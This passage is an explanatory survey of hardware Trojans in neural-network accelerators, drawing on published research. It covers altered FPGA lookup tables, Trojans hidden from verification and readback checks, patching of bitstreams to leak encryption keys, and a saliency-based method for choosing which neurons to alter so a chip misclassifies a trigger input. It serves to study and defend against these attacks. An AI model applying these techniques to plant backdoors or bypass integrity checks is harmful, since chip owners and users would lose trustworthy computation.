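# Hardware Trojans in neural-network accelerators: altered lookup tables and third-party chip designs

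## How a neural network runs on a chip, and where the chip can be altered

A neural network runs as a long series of multiplications and additions. Ordinary processors can do this arithmetic, but large networks usually run on accelerators, which are chips or parts of chips that do it quickly and with little power. The owner of a network normally trusts the accelerator to compute what the model specifies.

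A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit made during its design, manufacture or configuration. Engineers had already studied Trojans in other circuits when Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, described what they call the first such attack on a neural network.

Accelerators differ in how much of their behaviour can be changed after manufacture. Graphics processors (GPUs) are general-purpose and programmable, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that they bring in roughly 80% of accelerator revenue. The logic of an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is permanently fixed at manufacture, which trades flexibility for efficiency on a narrow set of operations. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is an ASIC. Apple builds a fixed-function accelerator into its own chips, and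 *Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026) reports that nearly every iPhone and iPad in use contains one. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is between the two. Its owner sets the logic by loading a configuration file after manufacture, and can load a different one later.

Research on Trojans in neural-network hardware concentrates on ASICs and FPGAs. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) excludes GPUs because small devices such as sensors and cameras have tight limits on power and chip area, and so need custom hardware. The makers of these devices often outsource its manufacture.

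### One prediction, step by step

A network consists of layers, and each layer does the same kind of work. Clements and Lao write it as

H_l = f_l(W_l · H_{l-1})

Here H_{l-1} is the list of numbers that the previous layer outputs, W_l is the layer's table of weights (the numbers set by training), and f_l is the activation function, a simple nonlinear function that the layer applies to each result. A neuron with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −4 computes the weighted sum 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 2. A common activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron outputs 2. If a tampered circuit used −8 in place of −4, the sum would be −2 and the output would be 0.

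*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes how the first TPU organises this work. The chip copies the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, from the host computer's memory into a buffer on the chip, then reads weights from a separate memory. A matrix unit, which is a grid of 256 by 256 small multipliers, multiplies inputs by weights, and a bank of accumulators (registers that keep running totals) adds up the products. An activation unit applies f to each total and returns the results to the buffer, where they become the inputs to the next layer. After the last layer, the chip writes the final scores to the host's memory. Later TPUs are far larger but still centre on a matrix unit of this type.

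The weights cause most of the traffic. Fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory uses 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, according to Patel and Singh, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. Many accelerators also have too little internal memory for a whole model, so they load and use the weights one slice at a time. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) examines a commercial accelerator that receives the weights and inputs for the current layer with no information about which model they belong to. This makes an attack harder, because a Trojan inside such a chip receives a stream of unlabelled numbers and needs some way to recognise when to act.

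Chips also save energy through quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. In a standard version given by Warnecke and colleagues, a number a becomes the integer q(a) = ⌊a/s + p⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, p is the integer that stands for zero, and the step size s is the width of the original range divided by 2^b − 1 for b bits. For weights between −1 and 1 in 8 bits, s is about 0.0078. With p at 0, a weight of 0.5 becomes 63, which converts back to about 0.494. This small error allows large savings. Jouppi and colleagues report that an 8-bit integer multiplication takes a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one. Current chips use even fewer bits, and Patel and Singh list hardware with native 4-bit formats.

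### Two different lookup tables

Hardware engineers use the term "lookup table" for two different things, and attackers can alter either.

The smaller one is the basic logic cell of an FPGA, and the abbreviation LUT here always means this cell. A LUT with k inputs stores 2^k bits, one for each possible combination of inputs. According to *Testing and Fault Tolerance Techniques for CNT-Based FPGAs* (2025), the bits sit in memory cells, and the inputs control a selector switch that passes one of them to the output. Because the LUT reads out a stored answer for each combination, it can implement any logic function of its inputs.

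*Parallel Programming for FPGAs* (Kastner, Matai and Neuendorffer, 2018) uses the standard example, a two-input AND gate. The gate should output 1 only when both inputs are 1, so its four stored bits are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The last column below shows the same cell after someone changes the third bit.

| Input A | Input B | Stored bit: AND gate | Stored bit: after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
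| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The altered cell outputs A and ignores B. Suppose A means "the password is correct" and B means "this user may open the file". The original gate outputs 1 only when both are true, while the altered one outputs 1 for any user with a correct password. The wiring, the number of cells, and the outputs for three of the four input combinations are unchanged. The altered gate will pass any test that never tries A = 1 with B = 0.

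FPGAs mostly use LUTs with four to six inputs. A six-input LUT stores 64 bits, and changing one bit affects one of the 64 input combinations. These bits come from the bitstream, the configuration file that sets an FPGA's LUTs and wiring. *ARIANNA* (2025), a paper on designing FPGA fabrics, explains that each bit of this file controls a specific element, such as a LUT's contents or a routing connection. Kastner and colleagues count more than a billion configuration bits in large devices, which is too many to check by eye.

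The other kind is a function table, which stores approximate values of a mathematical function. The chip uses the input as an address and reads the value stored there. Accelerators need these tables because some activation functions take a lot of computation. ReLU takes only a comparison with zero, but the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), involves an exponential and a division. *A Systolic Array Architecture for Nonlinear Activation Functions and Softmax Computation* (2026) describes exact computation of such functions as often infeasible in hardware and lists tables among the usual substitutes.

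Size limits the use of lookup tables. A table with w_in input bits and w_out output bits takes up w_out × 2^(w_in) bits (Khataei and Bazargan, 2026, *Lossless Compression of Lookup Tables for Hardware Applications*). A table with 8 bits in and 8 out takes up only 2,048 bits, but one with 12 in and 12 out takes up 49,152, and designers rarely use a plain table beyond that size. For finer resolution, they split the function into pieces and approximate each one, but still store the starting values or coefficients in tables.

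Changing an entry in a function table alters a number, whereas changing a bit in a LUT alters logic. In a sigmoid table, the entry for an input of 3 should hold about 0.95. If an attacker overwrites it with 0, every neuron that looks up that entry outputs 0, while all other inputs still give the right value. Many neurons may use one table, so the damage can spread widely. The integer-only scheme in *Memory-Efficient Integer-Only Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, shares each table across every part of the network that uses the same function. Sharing also constrains the attacker, because overwriting an entry that ordinary inputs often reach would spoil ordinary predictions, and someone would notice.

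The two kinds can overlap physically, since an FPGA designer may build a function table out of many LUTs.

### Who handles the design

Few companies make a chip alone. They often start with intellectual property (IP) cores, which are reusable circuit designs that other companies supply. An IP core can be a complete accelerator. The vendor writes the design, so it can hide almost any circuit in the core, and every product that uses the core will then contain that circuit. The buyer usually has no copy known to be free of Trojans (a golden model) to compare the core with.

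The chip designer combines purchased cores with its own circuits, typically processors, memory and the connections between them. A dishonest employee, or an intruder with access to the design files, could add logic anywhere in the combined design. Warnecke and colleagues also consider attacks by an outsider who intercepts design files sent between companies.

Design tools then translate the designer's description into a netlist, a list of logic cells and the connections between them. For an FPGA, the tools also assign each cell to a position on the device and write the bitstream. A corrupted tool could change the circuit after the last time a person reads the design. Amgain and colleagues give an example specific to neural networks, in which a malicious FPGA toolchain tampers with the assignment of weights to the chip's internal memory.

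An ASIC's layout next goes to the foundry, the factory that turns it into silicon. Foundry staff could add or rewire gates before production. Clements and Lao raise the possibility that a government might press a foundry, or even a designer, to alter chips bound for other countries. An FPGA foundry is less able to target a particular circuit, because it makes the blank device before anyone has decided which circuit it will run.

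The integrator comes last. This is the company that builds the chip into a car, camera or server and loads the model. It could load a tampered bitstream onto an FPGA, or tamper with the model while converting it for the chip. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) identifies this conversion as an attack surface in its own right. For example, other researchers have built models whose bad behaviour appears only after quantization.

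Warnecke and colleagues judge that one dishonest party in this chain is often enough to alter the chip. Amgain and colleagues point to documented backdoors in military-grade FPGAs and secure-boot modules, but acknowledge that there is no widespread record of incidents involving deep-learning accelerators.

### Triggers, payloads and backdoors

A hardware Trojan has a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it does once activated. The trigger has to be rare because manufacturers test chips after fabrication. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) notes that a Trojan can pass those tests if it almost never acts.

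*Security of Neural Networks from Hardware Perspective* (Xu, Arafin and Qu, 2021) sorts triggers into three types. A bit trigger is a hidden extra pin that switches the chip into its malicious mode. A combinational trigger responds to current data, which can be a whole input, a few of its pixels or a value computed partway through the network. A sequential trigger activates after several inputs arrive in a particular order. Lee and colleagues add triggers that respond to the chip's control signals instead of its data, for example to repeated access to one memory address.

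A Trojan's payload can act at any stage of a prediction. In the attacks that Xu and colleagues survey, some Trojans reset the input to zero or substitute another input. Others disable some of the multipliers or add gates that modify the activation function. Still others disturb the values passing between layers or replace the final label with a wrong one. Replacing the label gives the attacker certain control over the answer, whereas later layers may cancel out a disturbance in an early layer. Clements and Lao found that altering one operation usually has little effect on the output of a deep network, so an attacker usually has to alter several.

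A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model, and two conditions define it. Let x be an ordinary input with correct label y, let x′ be the same input with the trigger added, and let y_t be the label the attacker wants. A backdoored system f then satisfies

f(x) = y and f(x′) = y_t

The trigger might be a small red square in the corner of a photograph. The attacker pastes the trigger pattern over part of the image and leaves the rest unchanged. Amgain and colleagues write the triggered image as x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ, where x is the original image, δ is the pattern, and m is a mask that is 1 where the pattern goes and 0 elsewhere.

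Researchers use two measures to evaluate an attack. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the system gets right, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label. An attack needs a high success rate and must keep clean accuracy close to its original high level, because a network that also fails on ordinary inputs will soon be taken out of service.

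Many Trojans are unrelated to backdoors. Lee and colleagues, for example, describe payloads that leak secret data or drain a device's battery. Even among Trojans that change predictions, some respond only to one exact input chosen in advance. Amgain and colleagues consider this easier to achieve than making the network fail on a range of images whenever they carry the same pattern.

### What a check of the model file misses

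Most work on backdoors concerns the model itself. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) distinguishes three kinds. In data poisoning, the attacker adds examples with the trigger and a wrong label to the training set, and the network learns to associate the two. In a weight backdoor, the attacker edits the trained weights directly. In an architectural backdoor, the attacker changes the network's structure, for instance by adding a branch that stays inactive until the trigger appears.

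These three kinds of backdoor differ in how well they survive attempts to remove them. Childress and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights and retrained on clean data. The attack success rate of a conventional backdoor fell below 2%, while that of an architectural one was still 96.2%, because the added branch remained in the network. But all three change either the model's weights or its graph of operations, and a defender could find that change.

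An altered chip can change how a model behaves without changing the model file. Suppose a company publishes a model with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file. A customer downloads the model, computes the hash and gets a match. The match shows that the file was intact before loading, but an altered accelerator could still replace a few weights as they arrive, where the software cannot see the change. Warnecke and colleagues built their attack around this gap, and they conclude that cryptographic checks of the model are ineffective against it.

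Some attacks change both the chip and the model. In Amgain and colleagues' design, the attacker adjusts a few of the model's weights, but the model still correctly classifies images that contain the trigger when it runs on an unaltered chip.

A tampered chip has to produce wrong answers at some point, and a tester can observe them by feeding inputs to the finished device. Finding an input that sets off the trigger is the hard part, though. Testing the model on a different computer doesn't require this search, but it can't detect changes to the chip.

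### Trojans and induced faults

An attacker can also corrupt a network by disturbing an unaltered chip while it runs, which hardware security researchers call fault injection. The best-known method is Rowhammer, which requires no physical access. A program reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Other attackers use laser or electromagnetic pulses, or briefly upset the chip's clock or power supply, causing timing errors in a circuit. Lee and colleagues report that disturbing the clock in 0.1% of cycles can significantly lower a network's accuracy.

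Fault injection can have effects like those of a Trojan. A flipped bit in a stored weight changes a prediction just as a substituted weight does, and attackers have used carefully chosen flips to plant backdoors. Clements and Lao distinguish the two by timing, since an attacker inserts a Trojan during production but injects faults once the device is in use. A Trojan also acts every time its trigger occurs, whereas a fault depends on the physics of a particular memory chip.

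Sources disagree on how practical Rowhammer is. Warnecke and colleagues call it unreliable in practice and cite work in which a single flip could take days. Lee and colleagues consider the threat practical and cite an experiment that flipped about 20 chosen bits in at most 100 seconds. The figures come from different experiments, so both may be right for their own conditions.

Reloading the weights from a good copy repairs flipped bits in memory, at least until the attacker returns, but it does not remove a Trojan in the circuit. The owner of an FPGA can remove altered LUTs by loading a clean bitstream, if one exists, but the owner of an altered ASIC has to replace the chip.

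## Altered logic tables in reconfigurable chips (2016 to 2024)

An FPGA's logic is stored as data, so an attacker can change it without access to a factory. *Trojan awakener* (Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik, 2023) contrasts this with ASICs, where inserting a Trojan takes considerable effort. Programmable hardware remains vulnerable after the product ships, even while the hardware is running.

The attacks in this section targeted processors and encryption circuits, not neural networks. They are relevant because an accelerator on an FPGA consists of the same kinds of cells, is built with the same design tools and is loaded onto the chip from the same kind of file.

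### A cell with 14 unreachable bits

A Trojan with a rare trigger is still part of the design, so an exhaustive simulation would activate it and reveal that the circuit violates its specification. *Malicious LUT* (Krieg, Wolf and Jantsch, 2016) presents a Trojan that avoids this kind of detection. The circuit matches its specification for every input at every stage of the design process until the tools write the bitstream. Only the bitstream contains the working Trojan, and its payload is always active from then on.

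Krieg and colleagues use a lookup table (LUT) with four inputs, which stores 16 bits, and connect all four inputs to the same signal. When the signal is 0, the LUT outputs the bit at entry 0000, and when it is 1, the bit at entry 1111. No other input combination can occur, so the other 14 bits never affect the output.

With two reachable bits, the cell can compute only four functions: always 0, always 1, a copy of the signal, or its inverse. Its 16 bits have 2^16 = 65,536 possible settings, so there are 2^14 = 16,384 ways to store each function, all of which behave identically. Simulation cannot distinguish them, and neither can a formal equivalence check, which proves mathematically that two circuits always give the same outputs. An attacker can therefore hide 14 bits of information in the cell without changing what the circuit does.

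EEJournal's *3 Tales of Hardware Hacking* (2017) reports that the researchers divided the 14 bits into two 7-bit codes, one for each reachable bit. Each code means either "keep" or "flip". A tampered version of the program that writes the bitstream looks for cells with four joined inputs and valid codes. When it finds one, it keeps or flips the reachable bits as instructed, but only in the output file. Only 4 of the 16,384 possible patterns are valid instructions, so the program is unlikely to alter a legitimate cell by accident. Four starting functions and four instructions give 16 combinations, matching the number of triggers reported in *Malicious LUT*.

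In the researchers' example, a processor reserves certain instructions for privileged users, but it also accepts a reserved instruction whenever a "bypass" signal is 1. A malicious LUT outputs that signal, and all four of the LUT's inputs carry the signal "this is instruction X".

| | Entry 0000 | The 14 unreachable bits | Entry 1111 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the design | 0 | "keep" and "flip" | 0 | Bypass is always 0 |
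| In the bitstream | 0 | No effect on the output | **1** | Bypass is 1 for instruction X |

In simulation, the processor blocks ordinary users from running instruction X, as the specification requires, but the finished chip lets any user run it.

A dishonest designer could insert such a cell by hand, but Krieg and colleagues altered the design tools so that an honest designer would produce the Trojan unknowingly. The altered synthesis tool, which produces the netlist, adds the cell only to the copy of the design in the computer's memory, so the design files don't contain it.

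EEJournal points out some practical difficulties. If the engineer closes the tools after synthesis and reopens them to write the bitstream, the malicious cell is lost along with the copy in memory. The attacker could save the cell in a netlist file, but a simple program could flag it as a LUT that no designer had specified. A tampered tool must also identify where in an unfamiliar circuit the cell would do damage, which a dishonest designer would already know.

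Krieg and colleagues also consider three detection techniques: UCI, FANCI and VeriTrust. Such tools look for logic that a circuit rarely or never uses, so a cell that always outputs 0 is an obvious candidate. According to EEJournal, however, an attacker can make the cell contribute to the circuit's normal function before activation, and these tools can then miss it.

### Checking the bitstream itself

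According to EEJournal, the researchers concluded that the most reliable check is to compare the bitstream with the original design, because only the bitstream contains the active Trojan. EEJournal also reported that the main obstacle is the secrecy of FPGA manufacturers' bitstream formats, which makes such a checker hard for outsiders to build.

Ahmed, Wiersema and Platzner (2019), in *Proof-Carrying Hardware Versus the Stealthy Malicious LUT Hardware Trojan*, nevertheless managed to catch the Trojan before it reached the chip. In proof-carrying hardware, the supplier of a circuit delivers it with a mathematical proof that it has certain properties. Wiersema (2021), in *Guaranteeing Properties of Reconfigurable Hardware Circuits with Proof-Carrying Hardware*, describes the procedure. The customer first writes a specification. The supplier builds the circuit, extracts the netlist from the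 finished bitstream, and combines it with the specification in a comparison circuit called a miter. Both halves of the miter receive the same input x, and its output is

e(x) = 1 if specification(x) ≠ bitstream(x), and e(x) = 0 otherwise

The supplier then has to prove that no input makes e(x) equal to 1. The customer extracts the netlist independently, rebuilds the miter and checks the proof, so the customer doesn't have to trust the supplier or the supplier's tools. Finding a proof can take a lot of computing time, but checking one usually takes much less.

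In the bypass example, let x be the signal "this is instruction X". The specification always gives 0, but the cell in the bitstream gives x. The miter's output is therefore x, which is 1 whenever someone runs the instruction, so no valid proof that the two match can exist. An honest supplier who tries to produce one discovers that the tools are infected. If the supplier is dishonest, customers who insist on a proof will not buy the circuit.

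This method depends on being able to read the bitstream. *Hardware Trojans in Reconfigurable Computing* (Ahmed, 2022) presents a complete process for the iCE40, a family of Lattice FPGAs. Outsiders, including Clifford Wolf, a co-author of *Malicious LUT*, have reconstructed the iCE40's bitstream format. Wiersema is cautious about relying on reconstructed formats because they may contain gaps and a manufacturer can change its format at any time.

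Wiersema's own solution configures a virtual FPGA with an open format on top of the real one. This makes the bitstream readable but, by published estimates, increases area and delay by a factor of 40 to 100. Few people would accept that for an accelerator, whose purpose is to save time and power. Proving a complete design correct can also become infeasible for large circuits, because the number of internal states grows so fast.

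### A Trojan with its connection missing

The Paderborn University group that developed this defence also found a way to defeat it. *Malicious Routing* (Ahmed, Wiersema and Platzner, 2021) describes an attack that delays the activation by one more step, until the FPGA receives its configuration.

Signals on an FPGA travel through programmable interconnect points, which are switches that join pieces of wire. In this attack, the tampered tools add a Trojan to the design and then disconnect it from the chip's inputs or outputs by opening a switch. The Trojan is still in the bitstream but cannot affect anything, so a bitstream check will correctly prove that the circuit matches its specification. The attack closes the switch while the FPGA is being programmed, and the Trojan becomes part of the working circuit.

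The connection itself activates the Trojan, so it needs no trigger logic. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that neither conventional testing nor existing bitstream checks could prevent the attack. The attack requires more access than *Malicious LUT*, because the attacker has to interfere with the programming step as well as the design tools.

One response is to read the configuration back from the chip after programming and compare it with the verified file. Duncan, Skipper and colleagues showed in *FLATS* that this check can fail too. Their attack used a malicious purchased IP core with access to the FPGA's internal configuration port, through which a running design can rewrite parts of its own chip. The core changed the configuration during operation and monitored the pins that a tester uses to read it back. When a readback began, the core restored the original bits before the check finished,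 so the tester saw a match.

### Adding a circuit to an existing bitstream

*Malicious LUT* and *Malicious Routing* both rely on tampered tools. An attacker who has only a finished bitstream has millions of bits and no description of what they do. Reverse engineering a complex design from them is slow and error-prone, but Puschner, Becker and colleagues (2024) showed in *Patching FPGAs* that an attacker can skip most of that work.

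The attacker must be able to obtain the bitstream, for example by intercepting a remote update or reading the memory chip that stores it, then interpret and change parts of it and load it back onto the device. The attacker finds the few signals that matter and designs an additional circuit separately. Software fits this circuit into cells and wires that the original design leaves unused. It changes only the bits that the addition affects, so the attacker doesn't need to understand the whole file.

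Puschner and colleagues tried this on OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip that protects keys and performs encryption. They ran it on an FPGA from the widely used Xilinx 7-Series, where it took up 51,756 LUTs. The table gives their results for four modifications. The times cover only the automated steps, not the work of designing each circuit.

| Modification | Added LUTs | Signals overridden | Bits changed | Time |
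|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record internal signals, including the encryption key | 34 | 0 | 8,541 | 108 s |
| Replace a block of encrypted output with the secret key, encrypted so that only the attacker can read it | 257 | 256 | 23,601 | 265 s |
| Replace instructions on their way to the processor, so that it encrypts with a key the attacker knows | 36 | 20 | 4,700 | 83 s |
| Insert a short program that sends out the secret key as an extra encrypted message | 412 | 38 | 32,715 | 502 s |

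All four modifications worked, and OpenTitan kept running. The largest modification increased the number of lookup tables by 0.8% and changed about 4 KiB of a 9.3 MiB file. Building the full OpenTitan design from source takes about half an hour.

The researchers used OpenTitan's public source code to locate the signals they wanted, but many attackers would not have the source code of their target. Keeping a design secret makes the attack harder, but the researchers argue that an attacker could still find the signals by partial reverse engineering, and they cite earlier work that identified OpenTitan's key registers this way.

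Some of the modifications would also be noticeable. When the Trojan replaces a block of output with the key, the recipient cannot decrypt that block, although this may look like a transmission error. In the last case study, the researchers also had difficulty finding a place for the extra logic, because the signal path they needed to intercept already had close to the longest delay the chip could tolerate.

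Puschner and colleagues describe an earlier attack on Cisco routers, in which researchers defeated a security FPGA with a simpler change, altering only the settings of its input and output pins.

### Bitstream encryption and its limits

Manufacturers try to prevent such tampering by encrypting and authenticating bitstreams. Encryption hides the contents from anyone without the key. Authentication adds a code, computed with a secret key, that lets the FPGA reject an altered file. If both worked as intended, an attacker could neither read a design nor load a changed version.

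Researchers have broken many of these schemes. Some used side-channel attacks, working out the key from the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions during decryption. Others probed the chip physically or exploited mistakes in the manufacturer's implementation. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, 2021) reports a full break of bitstream encryption on the Xilinx 7-Series, the family that Puschner and colleagues used. The flaw is in the silicon, so a software update cannot remove it from chips already in use.

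Once attackers have the keys, authentication adds little protection. Duncan and colleagues explain that an attacker can decrypt the bitstream, insert a Trojan, encrypt the file again and compute a new authentication code. The FPGA will then accept the file as genuine. Puschner and colleagues cite work in which an innocent-looking design passes the protection and then uses the internal configuration port to set up a Trojan from inside the chip.

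Even unbroken protection would not stop every attack, because it shows only that nobody has changed the file since its owner encrypted it. In *Malicious LUT*, the tampered tool alters the design before encryption, so the owner would encrypt and authenticate the Trojan with the rest of the design.

Designers can also fill unused cells with dummy logic, which leaves less room for an added circuit. This is difficult to do without disturbing the original design, and it would not stop someone from changing a cell already in use. Duncan and colleagues instead turn the spare capacity inside LUTs into small oscillators that an infrared camera can locate through the back of the chip. A change to a cell disturbs the expected pattern. On a 28-nanometre Xilinx FPGA, this method increased LUT use by less than 12%.

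Self-tests can also miss a Trojan. *Insights into the Mind of a Trojan Designer* (2019) gives the example of an encrypted USB drive that checks its encryption circuit with a fixed test key before it loads the user's key. The Trojan makes the drive keep using the test key. The self-test still passes, since the encryption is correct for that key, but the attacker can read everything on the drive.

### What an attacker would still need to target an accelerator

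An accelerator on an FPGA would be exposed to the same methods. A compromised tool could alter its cells, and an attacker with the bitstream could add circuits in unused space. In the third OpenTitan modification, the most relevant example, the researchers intercepted instructions between the memory and the processor and replaced some of them. A similar circuit between an accelerator's memory and its multipliers could in principle replace weights, and the stored model file would still pass a hash check. An attacker could also alter function tables if the FPGA stores them in LUTs or in memory that the bitstream fills.

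Knowing which cells to change is harder. Cryptographic circuits contain useful clues. A common version of the AES encryption standard uses a 128-bit key, for instance, so an attacker can look for registers of that width. To test a candidate, the attacker writes a known value into it and checks whether the encrypted output changes as predicted.

Duncan and colleagues attacked an FPGA circuit that computes a SHA-3 hash, compares it with an expected value and outputs "pass" or "fail". Since a random input almost never passes, they guessed that the signal least likely to be 1 was the final decision. They got the probabilities from the FPGA vendor's power-analysis software. They then set all 16 bits of one four-input lookup table to 1, and the circuit accepted every input.

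A neural network rarely depends on one cell in this way. Its output combines many weighted sums, and Clements and Lao found that changing a single operation usually has little effect. Accelerators also reuse their hardware, so if a model with one million weights runs on 1,000 multipliers, each multiplier handles about 1,000 weights for every prediction. A permanent change to one multiplier would affect all of those weights and might noticeably reduce clean accuracy. To change only one chosen weight, the Trojan would have to track which step the computation has reached.

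The closest equivalent to the pass-or-fail cell is the circuit that selects the label with the highest score, if the accelerator performs that step itself. An attacker could force it to choose the same label every time, but the owner would soon notice, so the change needs a trigger. In the privileged-instruction example, the processor already had a signal that identified the instruction. An image classifier has no existing signal for a trigger such as a red square in the corner, so the attacker would have to add a circuit to recognise it or find another way to detect it.

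The attacker also needs information about the model. If the weights come from external memory, the bitstream shows how the chip multiplies numbers but not which multiplications determine a particular label. Wiersema describes a similar obstacle in virtual FPGAs, where an attacker who tampers with the underlying hardware cannot know where the sensitive signals of later circuits will be. The bitstream would reveal more if the accelerator were built for one fixed model, with the weights stored in its logic.

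*Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (Klix, 2023) examines the difficulties of reverse engineering FPGA designs and provides open-source tools for analysing netlists. Such tools can help an attacker identify a multiplier or a memory controller, but a neuron's importance depends on the trained weights. A dishonest designer who has both the circuit's source and the model would need much less reverse engineering than someone who starts with the bitstream.

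## Clements and Lao: changing a few neurons in the circuit (2018)

An attacker who starts from a bitstream cannot easily tell which parts of an accelerator matter for a particular prediction. Clements and Lao avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker has the trained model as well as the circuit. They ask how few neurons the attacker must alter to make the network misclassify one chosen input.

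### An attacker who can read the weights

The attacker works somewhere in the supply chain of a chip that contains a trained model. Clements and Lao suggest that a designer might hard-wire the weights into the circuit to gain speed and save power. Anyone who handles the design, such as the foundry, could then read the network's structure and every weight. The attacker has neither the training data nor the test data that the designer will use to check the finished chips.

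This is a strong assumption, because manufacturers usually design commercial accelerators before the models that will run on them exist. It fits a chip built for one fixed model.

The attacker picks one input, the trigger, and tries to make the chip misclassify it. The attack is targeted if the chip has to give a particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. The chip's outputs for all other inputs should stay the same, since the attacker doesn't know which images the designer will test. The added circuitry also has to be small enough to go unnoticed.

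With this much access, the attacker could change the weights. Clements and Lao expected that to work much like existing software Trojans and fault injection, so they studied attacks that leave the weights correct but change the operations the circuit performs with them. In the slides for a related talk, *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Network Operations* (Clements and Lao, 2018), they point out that analysing the model's architecture or weights cannot reveal such a change.

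### Finding the neurons that matter

The method borrows from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. An attacker creates one by searching for the pixels that most affect the output and changing them. Clements and Lao apply the same kind of search to the values inside the network. The Trojan changes those values partway through the computation and leaves the input unaltered.

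The attacker first chooses a layer l and splits the network there. Let x̃ be the trigger input and let L be the last layer. Then

H_{l-1} = F_{0:l-1}(x̃)

H_l = F_{l:l}(H_{l-1})

output = F_{l+1:L}(H_l)

Here F_{0:l-1} is all the layers before the chosen one, F_{l:l} is the chosen layer, and F_{l+1:L} is all the layers after it. The attacker runs the trigger through the first two parts and records their outputs, H_{l-1} and H_l. H_{l-1} will later help the Trojan detect the trigger, and the search starts from H_l.

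The attacker now needs a set of changes p such that F_{l+1:L}(H_l + p) gives the wrong label. Most entries of p should be zero, because the attacker must alter the circuit separately for each neuron with a non-zero entry.

To find these neurons, the attacker needs to know how each neuron in the layer affects the network's output scores, one for each possible label. Raising one neuron's value very slightly raises some scores, lowers others and hardly changes the rest. The Jacobian is a table of these effects, with one row per neuron and one column per label. Each entry gives the change in a score per unit of change in a neuron. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate the table directly, without trying each neuron in turn.

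A saliency map then reduces each row of the Jacobian to a single number that shows how useful the neuron is to the attacker. Let J(n, c) be the entry for neuron n and label c, and let c₀ be the label that the network currently predicts. For an untargeted attack, the value for neuron n is

S(n) = β_p · |J⁻(n, c₀)| + β_s · Σ J⁺(n, c), summed over all other labels c

J⁻ keeps only the negative entries, J⁺ keeps only the positive ones, and both set the rest to zero. A neuron therefore gets a high value if raising its output lowers the score of the current label and raises the scores of others. The constants β_p and β_s weight these two effects.

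A targeted attack with target label t uses

S(n) = β_p · |J⁻(n, c₀)| + β_a · J⁺(n, t) + β_s · Σ |J⁻(n, c)|, summed over the remaining labels c

This version also rewards neurons that raise the target's score and hold down the scores of the remaining labels.

In this invented example, a network correctly classifies an image as a 4, and the attacker wants it to output 9. The layer has three neurons, there are three possible labels, and all the constants are 1.

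| Neuron | Effect on score for 4 | Effect on score for 9 | Effect on score for 7 | S, untargeted | S, targeted at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | +0.5 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| B | +0.4 | +0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Neuron A is the best choice for both attacks. Neuron C is nearly as good if any wrong label will do, but it mostly raises the score for the 7, so it is the worst choice for a targeted attack. If the scores start at 2.0 for the 4, 1.2 for the 9 and 0.5 for the 7, raising A by 1 changes them to 1.4, 1.7 and 0.4. Changing this one neuron makes the network classify the input as a 9.

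In a real network these effects shift as the values change, so the algorithm adjusts the most useful neuron, recalculates the Jacobian, and repeats until the label changes. Some activation functions also limit a neuron's value. Tanh, for example, only produces values between −1 and 1. If A were already at 0.6, it could rise by only 0.4, which would leave the 4 ahead. The algorithm would then lock A and try another neuron. For targeted attacks, Clements and Lao added a second saliency map that finds neurons to lower, which made the search faster.

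The search takes the best available step each time, so it may miss the smallest possible set of neurons.

### Trigger and payload

When the search ends, the attacker knows which values should activate the Trojan (H_{l-1}) and what the Trojan should then change (p). Clements and Lao give only simplified block diagrams of how a circuit could do this. The trigger is a circuit that recognises the recorded values as they arrive from the previous layer. The payload could be a selector that normally passes on the correct result but switches to the attacker's value when the trigger activates. Alternatively, the attacker could modify some multipliers to give wrong products only for those recorded values, or alter the activation function. In the slides, Clements and Lao target the activation functions of every layer except the output layer.

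Clements and Lao measure how much hardware an attacker must change by counting the modified neurons. This leaves out the circuitry needed to recognise the trigger. In one of their test networks, each neuron in layer 5 receives 3 × 3 × 80 = 720 numbers from layer 4. Comparing all 720 with stored values would take a lot of extra circuitry. Checking only a few would take less, but an ordinary image would then be more likely to set off the Trojan.

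The measure also works best for a chip in which every neuron has its own circuit. The first layer of the same network has 15,680 neurons because it applies 20 small filters at each of 28 × 28 positions in the image. The 784 neurons in each filter's output use the same weights. If an accelerator computes them in turn on shared multipliers, a Trojan would also need timing logic to alter just one.

### Results by layer

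Clements and Lao tested the method on two standard sets of small images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. They trained a seven-layer network on each set, reaching test accuracy above 99% on MNIST and above 80% on CIFAR-10. They ran each experiment at least 1,000 times and averaged the results.

The table shows the results when the trigger was an ordinary test-set image and the neurons' values had no upper limit. The percentages are from the paper, and the approximate counts follow from each layer's size.

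| Layer | MNIST: neurons in layer | Changed for any wrong label | Changed for a chosen label | CIFAR-10: neurons in layer | Changed for any wrong label | Changed for a chosen label |
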